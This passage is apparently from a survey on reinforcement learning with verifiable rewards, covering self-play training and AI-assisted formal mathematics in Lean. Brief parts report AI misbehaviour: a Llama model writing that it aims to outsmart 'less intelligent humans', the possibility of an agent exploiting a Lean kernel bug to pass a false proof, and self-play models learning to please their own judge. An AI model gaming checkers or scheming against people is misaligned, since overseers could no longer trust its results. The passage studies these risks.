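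A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts Yue and colleagues allowed, would include the right answer 64 percent of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating pass@k as a perfect measure for this reason. To address this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. For equally hard AIME problems, they found at least one for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. The pattern was the same in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a set of tests by guessing.

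A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) tested. Training on such solutions could therefore still help small models in a way that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had not, although the solutions came from a machine rather than from human experts.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got right only after RLVR. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* describes a repeat on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. It concludes that RLVR does not expand what a model can do. The fall is weak support for such a firm conclusion, since on a test of 30 problems it would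 be a difference of one problem.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied what a base model needs to improve. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30. Before training, Qwen checked its work, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backward from the target more often than Llama did.

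Gandhi and colleagues then had another language model write Countdown solutions that displayed these habits, and trained Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits, but blank reasoning of the same length did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages rich in the habits also closed the gap, so ordinary human writing could supply what Llama had lacked.

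### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and improved nearly as much as it did with correct rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
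| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so a model that improves when trained on them must already have had the ability. Such rewards should encourage and discourage each habit equally often, but Shao and colleagues trace the gain to GRPO's clip function, which stops counting an increase in a word's probability beyond a set ratio, say 1.2. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach that limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, whereas a word at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Training on random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This model tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Before training, 60.9 percent of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. With training,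 the share of answers containing code rose from 65 to over 90 percent.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two rival explanations. One is that stronger models benefit from random rewards regardless of model family, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. The other is memorization. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Many of the problems were evidently in Qwen's pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models do much worse on problems given in the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the format.

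Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo2, a model with public training data, and sometimes made them worse. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training text. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Correct rewards may therefore still teach something, but the experiment shows that a higher score on an old test, with one family of models, is poor evidence of a new ability. Qwen models remain popular in this research, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same signs of memorization in the newer Qwen3-8B.

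### Evidence that training adds something

Yue and colleagues had found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model overtook its trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, on AIME 2024 as the number of attempts per problem grew. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed both models with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this stricter measure, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

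Wen and colleagues also explain how a verifier that never reads the reasoning can improve it. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group of answers, the average advantage, which is the score GRPO uses to make an answer more or less likely, approaches:

- (1 − p)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning
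- −p(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning (p = 0.2), and that sound attempts earn a reward of 1 rather than 0 90% of the time (α = 0.9), while unsound attempts do so 10% of the time (β = 0.1). The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is then about 0.44. After subtracting the mean reward and dividing by σ, sound attempts average about +1.46 and unsound attempts about −0.36. Training favors sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β, even though some unsound attempts earn rewards.

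However, the formula requires p to be above zero, so it describes sound reasoning becoming more common, which Yue and colleagues would accept, rather than appearing where there was none. The measurements are the better argument, but they depend on how many of the base model's rare correct answers were reached by luck. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning and checked that model's reliability by hand. Yue and colleagues read the solutions themselves, but only for a few dozen problems and for smaller models. Having people read more of the 32-billion-parameter model's solutions would help resolve this part of the dispute.

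Another reply is that the training runs were too short. The ProRL paper reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL view is that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, the independent researcher Yang (2026) tested 20 trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including a later version, ProRL v2. Yang divided each model's gain in single-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing an answer before the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. Yang calls the last part reach, and subtracts from it the problems that only the starting model solved. Reach never exceeded 2.1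 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average will fail all eight tries about two-thirds of the time, so this measure ought to make new abilities look more common than they are.

At the length limit ProRL v2 was trained with, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers within the limit. That can be valuable to a user who pays for every token, but it isn't new knowledge. Across Yang's models, on the problems where training had helped the model finish, raising the starting model's limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens raised its score from 44 to 80 percent, above the trained models' 68 percent at the shorter limit. These results don't rule out the original ProRL claim, because all 20 models began from reasoning models that had already learned from stronger models' solutions, which may have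 left less for reinforcement learning to add.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got the largest increase in pass@256. They had five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, attempt every practice problem 256 times, and sorted the problems by how long the first success took. A stronger "teacher" model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model in training could do. That model learned from the solutions, practiced with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole cycle twice. Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 226 of the 538 cases where a model had failed a test problem on all 256 attempts, it could solve the problem after this training.

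This shows that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the teacher's solutions may be responsible. Cai and colleagues compared their method with the base models and with ordinary RLVR, and neither comparison separates the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the practice. The starting scores are also oddly low. Their Qwen3-8B solved only 23.3 percent of AIME 2024 and 12.2 percent of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) that the base version of that model solved 68.3 percent of the AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. A tight length limit or an unsuitable prompt could have lowered the scores, in which case some of the "new" solutions were already within the model's ability. Still, the method used only 60 to 103 solution traces per model.

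### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues approached the question by changing how a base model writes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then went back to the base model, altered one feature of its writing at a time, and calculated how much of the gain each change recovered:

recovery = (score with the change − base score) / (trained score − base score)

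If RLVR only makes likely solutions likelier, sharpening the base model's probabilities should have the same effect. One test of this used a sampler that aimed to raise the probability of each complete response to the fourth power and rescale. With two possible responses at 60 and 40 percent, the first would rise to about 84 percent. The sampler added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 for three base models, but on AIME it was no better than always taking the most likely next token.

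In the main test, the base and trained models each picked their most likely next token for the same unfinished solution. If the picks agreed, the base model generated the next token by its usual random sampling. If they differed, the trained model's pick was added to the solution. The picks differed at about 4 percent of positions, and using the trained model's picks there raised the score to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 86.5 and 106.6 percent for three pairs of models, one of them from the Llama family.

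All 1,920 solutions written this way began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the base model start with "Alright" and continue on its own, which recovered 35 percent of the gain. In another version, they used the trained model to find where the two models disagreed, but inserted the base model's own first choice at those points.

| How the solution was written | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
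|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's first choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model alone | 19.3 | 40.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |

The last row matters because the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution and the base model 0.3 times. In one successful solution, the trained model wrote "Wait" just after a total of 809, which led it to check for double counting. A rule inserted the word after a formula whenever the base model was about to start a new heading. This more than halved the score, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. Pauses and openings were also a tiny part of what the trained model contributed.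 In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words.

These results fit the view that RLVR brings out existing ability. The base model wrote 96 percent of each solution, including most of the algebra, and a single word with no mathematical content recovered a third of the gain. The model must have learned from human text to associate that sort of opening with more careful work.

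These results also fit the view that RLVR adds ability. Someone who can carry out every step of a proof but doesn't know which step to try next can't prove the theorem. Neither sharpening, fixed rules nor the base model's first choices supplied most of what the trained model had learned about what to try next. The interventions are also more numerous than 4 percent suggests, since solutions average 6,217 tokens and so contain about 250 interventions each.

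With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the problems, against 61.4 for the trained model and 61.6 for the base model. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that its own pass@256 did not reflect, because its attempts varied too little. The combination's lead over the base model is within the margin of error, though, and Zhang and colleagues say the result does not establish that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could never have produced.

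### Small models and open problems

The largest model trained in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The training was also short, with Yue and colleagues' own run making about 460,000 attempts at problems, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A larger base model will occasionally succeed at more problems, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce, and a longer run has more time to build on early ones. The results are therefore good evidence about small models trained briefly, but much weaker evidence about the systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics.

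Those systems have gone beyond anything in human text, but this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. A new proof can consist of steps that people have written many times, in an order nobody had tried, and a base model might in principle produce it once in a trillion attempts. However, saying that the ability was "already there" means little in practice if nobody could run that many attempts, and a limit that loose would hardly restrict what AI can do. AI would still depend on human text, but that text already exists, so experts wouldn't need to write more solutions.

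To find out what RLVR adds, researchers would have to control the pretraining text. They could invent a programming language with unusual rules and pretrain a large model on text that explains its basic operations but leaves out a certain technique. They would pretrain a second copy on the same text plus worked examples of the technique. Both models would then train with RLVR on problems ranging from easy to very hard, without a teacher's solutions and for at least as long as R1-Zero did. Finally, researchers would test both models on new problems that require the technique and have long programs as answers, so that guessing would be very unlikely to work.

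The version of the first model from before RLVR would take the same test, with the same limit on response length and as many attempts as the compute used for RLVR would allow. If it still failed on problems that the trained version regularly solved, RLVR would have added an ability that human text had not supplied. If it also solved them, or if only the copy that had read the examples learned the technique, human text would be limiting what the model could do.

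## Whether a model can set and mark its own tasks

R1-Zero trained without worked solutions, but it still practiced on problems written mostly by people. Such problems are expensive to produce, and a model stops learning from them once it always gets them right, so several groups have had models write their own problems. Software can sometimes work out the answers. When it can't, the model has to mark its own work, which is much riskier.

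### Problems that Python can answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model play two roles: a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task consists of a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The proposer usually writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the model doesn't need to know the answer to its own question. The solver then has to work out whichever part is missing:

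- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that fits. Python tests the program on further examples that the solver hasn't seen.

Before a task enters training, software checks that the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice. The solver earns 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. For a valid task, the proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.75, and if it succeeds in six, the proposer earns 0.25. This reward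 favors tasks that are hard but possible, and they have to get harder as the solver improves. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 percent. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6 percent, but it started from the general version of Qwen. Training that general version on self-set tasks brought it to 46.8 percent. On mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored 45.8 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for the coding model trained on self-set tasks. Overall, self-set tasks were therefore nearly as good as human-written ones, but not clearly better.

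The coding model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, though it practiced only on code tasks. Some of that gain may be a real transfer of skill, but Qwen models also gained a lot from Shao and colleagues' random rewards, and a Llama model's mathematics score rose by only 3.4 points when it practiced on self-set tasks. Learning to set good tasks also seems to have mattered less than having plenty of them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the general Qwen model's score fell only slightly, from 46.8 to 45.4.

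Other software can do the checking in place of Python. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a model that practiced on optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, with a standard optimization program as the check. The model beat most methods that had used expert-annotated examples. A proof assistant could do the checking in mathematics.

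Zhao and colleagues conclude that training without human-written tasks still requires human oversight. In one of its solutions, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they call an "uh-oh moment".

### Letting the majority decide

Python can't directly answer a mathematics question written in ordinary English. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, treated the solver's most common answer as the correct one. They made two copies of a base model, one to write questions and one to answer them. The solver answers each question ten times, and p is the share of its answers that match the most common one. The proposer earns

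1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. If half the answers agree, this comes to 1; if nine in ten agree, it is only 0.2. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and software keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, earning 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 for anything else.

Three rounds of this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1 percent. After a fourth round, it fell to 46.5. Smaller models peaked earlier. One likely reason is that the majority answers used for marking became less accurate as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each round, assuming that the answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model, were right. The majority answer matched GPT-4o's for 79 percent of questions in the first round, 69 percent in the second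 and 63 percent in the third. *R-Diverse* offers another explanation that may also be true, which is that the questions look varied but keep returning to the same underlying patterns.

A wrong answer key trains the model to make mistakes. Suppose a solver answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong number 12 times and the right one four times. If each answer's reward is the share of the group that agrees with it, each wrong answer gets 12/16, or 0.75, and each right one gets 4/16, or 0.25. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of +0.58 and the right ones −1.73. (Rewards of 1 and 0, as in R-Zero, give the same advantages.) Training makes the mistake more common until all 16 answers agree. Each answer then gets the full reward, so every advantage is zero and the reward can't correct the error. R-Zero's filter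 would usually discard a question with this much agreement, but it would keep one on which seven of ten answers agreed, even if all seven were wrong.

Majority voting can work even when most answers are wrong, as long as the mistakes are scattered. If five of 16 answers are right and the other 11 are all different, each right answer gets a reward of 0.31 and each wrong one gets 0.06. The method fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly or when the question has no definite answer.

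### Self-play with and without a filter

Researchers had mostly tried to prevent such failures by improving the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether the choice of tasks matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model to predict what Python programs would print, with the same model writing the programs. The runs differed in three ways:

- The solver's reward depended either on the program's real output or on agreement among 16 answers, as in the example above.
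- The proposer earned more when the solver failed. To decide whether the solver had failed, the training program used either the real output or the output that the proposer had claimed.
- A filter was either on or off. When on, it admitted a program only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. When off, everything in a readable format went into training.

Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a language they had invented, with only 15 operations and two whole-number variables. The language was not in the model's pretraining data, and every valid program outputs a single whole number, so the output can't be ambiguous. The table shows the share of test programs whose output the model predicted correctly.

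| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
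| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the real output. With it off, every Python run ended near zero, far below where the model had started. In the runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers agreed almost perfectly after about 200 steps but were almost always wrong. The runs that rewarded the real output failed because the proposer began to write programs whose output can change each time they are executed, for instance because Python may list the members of a set in a different order. Even a perfect solver can't reliably predict such an output, so the reward stopped being informative.

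The invented language separates these two causes. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for giving the real output stayed near their starting score, because the language rules out ambiguous outputs. Solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. Rewarding agreement can therefore make a model worse even when each question has only one right answer.

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected Python programs through the filter. At 5 percent, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test score only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. The score was still 0.651 at 20 percent, then collapsed to 0.004 at 40 percent, so a developer who watched only the test score would have had little warning. In another run, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5 percent through. The score at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69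 under a strict filter. It's odd that letting programs through late did more damage than doing so from the start, and this may mean that results vary a lot from run to run.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is enough to keep self-play stable and that no reward they tried is enough without it. The model did well when rewarded only for agreeing with itself, but it still depended on a verifier, because the filter runs each program and decides, without human judgment, whether the task has a definite answer. Running the program in Python also produces that answer, so the solver has no practical need to rely on agreement. No comparable program can establish that a legal question, let alone an essay topic, has one right answer.

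Learning also stalled with the strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. One remedy Pu and colleagues suggest is to add tasks from outside occasionally, which could mean going back to people for them.

### Attempts at open-ended tasks

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement has been strongest on tasks with the strongest checks. It ranks formal verifiers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. Self-play should therefore have the most trouble with open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing stories, because they have no formal verifier.

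In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the signal comes from hints. A proposer writes a request and a hint about how to answer it well. The solver first answers without the hint. The training program then calculates how much less likely that same answer becomes once the solver has the hint:

δ = average over tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)]

If the hint lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.57, that token contributes about 0.05, which is close to the averages in the study. The proposer gets a higher reward for a larger δ because a useful hint to a hard question is expected to change the answer a lot. The solver then trains to prefer its answer with the hint over its answer without it.

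But δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, and a bad hint can change it as much as a good one. *G-Zero* gives a mathematical guarantee of improvement, but it assumes that the hinted answers are usually better. In practice the gains were small. After two rounds, a Llama model's score in a test of open-ended chat rose from 24.1 to 27.9 percent, while a Qwen base model's fell from 8.9 to 8.5 percent. The Llama model may have used hints better because it had already been tuned to follow instructions. Both models improved slightly on average across all the tests, which included mathematics and instructions that software can check. A larger Qwen model scored the chat test by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody had to rate the answers, but such model judges generally learn what people like from human data.

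*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) added a third model, a judge, which scores the solver's answers. The proposer learns to set tasks on which the solver scores badly, and the solver learns to raise its scores. A fixed judge would eventually be unable to tell the solver's good answers from its better ones, so the judge trains too. It learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the solver's answer is expected to be better than the proposer's, since only the solver has been trained to answer. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks is expected to be better than one written in a single attempt.

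Over ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero and G-Zero for comparison, both peaked in the second round. This is the best evidence so far that self-play can keep working on open-ended tasks, but the result relied heavily on human judgment. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preferences that people and AI systems had curated together. With that judge frozen, the solver still achieved about 60 percent of the open-ended gain.

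The assumption that the assembled answer is better was also often wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside judge, preferred the assembled answer in only 21 percent of pairs in the first round, but in 70 to 80 percent in later rounds. Language models also graded the open-ended tests, so the final scores could partly reflect preferences that the graders share with the judge used in training. Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its test scores began to fall and reported the best version. A developer who did this in real use would rely on outside tests to tell when self-play had stopped helping.

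*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Scaling without a Verifier", uses programming contest problems and lacks a verifier only for the problem the model is trying to solve. Given a hard problem, a proposer invents easier related ones, each with a reference program and test inputs. Python runs the reference program to get the expected outputs, and the solver trains on these practice problems before returning to the original. One contest problem gave a list of numbers and asked, for each number, for the largest common divisor of any group of K numbers that includes it. One of the practice problems asked for the largest number that divides at least K members of the list.

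Yoshiyama and colleagues tested this on recent contest problems that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved sometimes, but less than 70 percent of the time. Practice without a verifier for the original problem raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points. This measurement is more reliable than the chat scores because solutions were checked against the contests' own hidden tests. Those tests are human input too, but they don't depend on anyone's taste. On problems that the model had solved at most 10 percent of the time, the gain was close to zero. Practice made the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, much as Yue and colleagues found for ordinary RLVR.

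### What "zero data" leaves out

In these papers, "zero data" means that nobody supplies new tasks or answers after pretraining. According to its project page, *R-Zero* improves models "starting with nothing but a base model. No data required." But the base model had already learned from human text, which is why R-Zero's proposer could write mathematics questions.

The text a model was pretrained on affects how much it gains from self-play. R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 5.1 points, but it raised the score of a Llama-derived model of the same size by only 2.1. Test-Time Self-Play brought almost no improvement where the base model rarely succeeded. A model that has gained no ability in a field from pretraining will probably write poor tasks and be unable to solve good ones.

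People also shape the training. The instructions for G-Zero's proposer list the kinds of request it should write, including emails, travel advice and role-play, and limit mathematics and logic to about one in six. Human ratings enter J-Zero through its judge. People must also choose the tests used to measure whether the training helped.

Even so, experts would save a lot of work if they didn't have to write new problems, and self-play can be useful without replacing human problems entirely. *R-Zero* reports that its 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it trained on human-labeled problems after each round of self-play than when it trained on human-labeled problems alone. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a version of R-Zero in which the proposer sees a few human-written examples and the solver practices on a mixture of human and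 generated tasks.

### A run long enough to tell

These experiments are too short to show whether a model can keep improving on its own tasks. R-Zero's best result came after 45 solver training steps and J-Zero's after 150, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to questions about images, reports that the solver was still improving in its fifth and last round.

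A convincing test would run for thousands of steps, with the stopping point fixed in advance. Neither the model nor its judge should be able to influence the final measurements. For programming, these could be scores on contest problems published after the base model's training and marked by the organizers' hidden tests. For open-ended work, they could be results such as whether people who followed the model's instructions were able to repair an appliance. For comparison, a second copy of the base model would train on human-written tasks with the same amount of computing power.

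If the self-taught copy kept improving after the other copy leveled off, the supply of human-written problems would no longer limit what the model could learn. But if its own judge's scores kept rising while the outside results stayed flat, it would only be learning how to get high scores from that judge.

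## Formal mathematics, where a computer checks every step

In mathematics, a model's proofs can be checked by a proof assistant, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, no matter who or what wrote it. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it had no easy way to check them. A proof assistant makes checking easy, as long as the proofs are written in its language. Outside games, formal mathematics should therefore be where verifiable rewards are most likely to remove dependence on expert data.

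### How a proof assistant works

Most mathematicians who use a proof assistant choose Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. This line has a statement and its proof:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

After the name, `(a b : ℕ)` introduces two natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement that a + b equals b + a comes before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. This proof only cites a result Lean already has. Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "use induction".

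Lean treats a statement as a type, much as other programming languages have a type for whole numbers, and a proof as an object of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks a proof by mechanically confirming that the object has the right type. The tactics and the AI that chose them can be complicated and unreliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

The kernel has two advantages over the verifier used to train R1-Zero. It checks the reasoning as well as the answer, so a lucky guess earns no reward. It also needs no answer key, so a model can try to prove a statement before anyone knows a proof or even whether the statement is true.

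A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner, who develops Lean, has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to all have the same bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

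Lean's users share a library of formal mathematics called Mathlib. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That proof took about 20 work-years and has 500,000 lines. At that rate, Mathlib would take one person about a century. The true figure could be quite different, since the Kepler proof used other software, but experts still put a great deal of labor into the library before AI could build on it.

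### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applied AlphaZero's method to Lean. AlphaProof works on a list of goals still to prove instead of a board position, and it chooses tactics instead of moves. For example, the goal might be to show that n² is even whenever n is even. One tactic assumes that n = k + k for some k. A second changes the goal to showing that n² = nk + nk, and a third has Lean confirm the algebra, which leaves no goals. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a search tries the promising ones. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher.

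AlphaProof's network first trained on text about mathematics and code, and then on about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. If it had started from random play instead, it would hardly ever have completed a proof.

AlphaProof needed far more practice problems than Lean's library contained, so DeepMind used autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof assistant. A language model turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, often with several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the proofs Lean accepted.

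Many of the translations were wrong, but this did less harm than wrong reference answers would have. A mistranslated problem is still a definite statement, so a correct proof or disproof of it is still useful for training. R-Zero, by contrast, used majority vote to decide the answers to its own questions, so it could train on false answers.

For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on large numbers of variants written by a language model, including simpler cases and generalizations, until it could solve the original. Yoshiyama and colleagues later did something similar with programming contests, but AlphaProof could also use Lean to check its attempts at the original problem.

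At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold. Some problems took up to three days of computation, far longer than contestants get. Human experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, so they still supplied the formal statements, though AlphaProof found its proofs itself.

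### Translating mathematics automatically

Autoformalization has improved quickly since 2022. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a language model translated only 25.3 percent of competition problem statements perfectly. Hales calls the translation of whole proofs, not just statements, a practical reality in 2026. In January, Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced in two weeks and covering much of a textbook. By May, a group at Meta had translated large parts of 26 textbooks.

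In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 30,300 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who held a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

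Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that Fermat's Last Theorem was true. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, explains that Claude's version of the proof follows an exposition that three mathematicians wrote in 1995. The model needed no human examples of this proof in Lean, but it had a human plan to follow. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI can replace the labor of formalization, but it doesn't show whether AI can find new mathematics.

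### The Riemann hypothesis

Evidence about new mathematics came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

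These zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. A zero with real part β contributes an error that grows roughly like x^β in the count of primes up to x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, β is 1/2 for all of these zeros, so the error stays close to √x. For example, the standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes among the first million numbers, and there are 78,498, a difference of about 130.

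Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, traces the argument back to Stepanov's method, which proved a similar statement for curves over finite number systems. To show that a curve could have only so many points, Stepanov built a polynomial that was zero several times over at each one. The polynomial (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at 2 because its first two derivatives are also zero there. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

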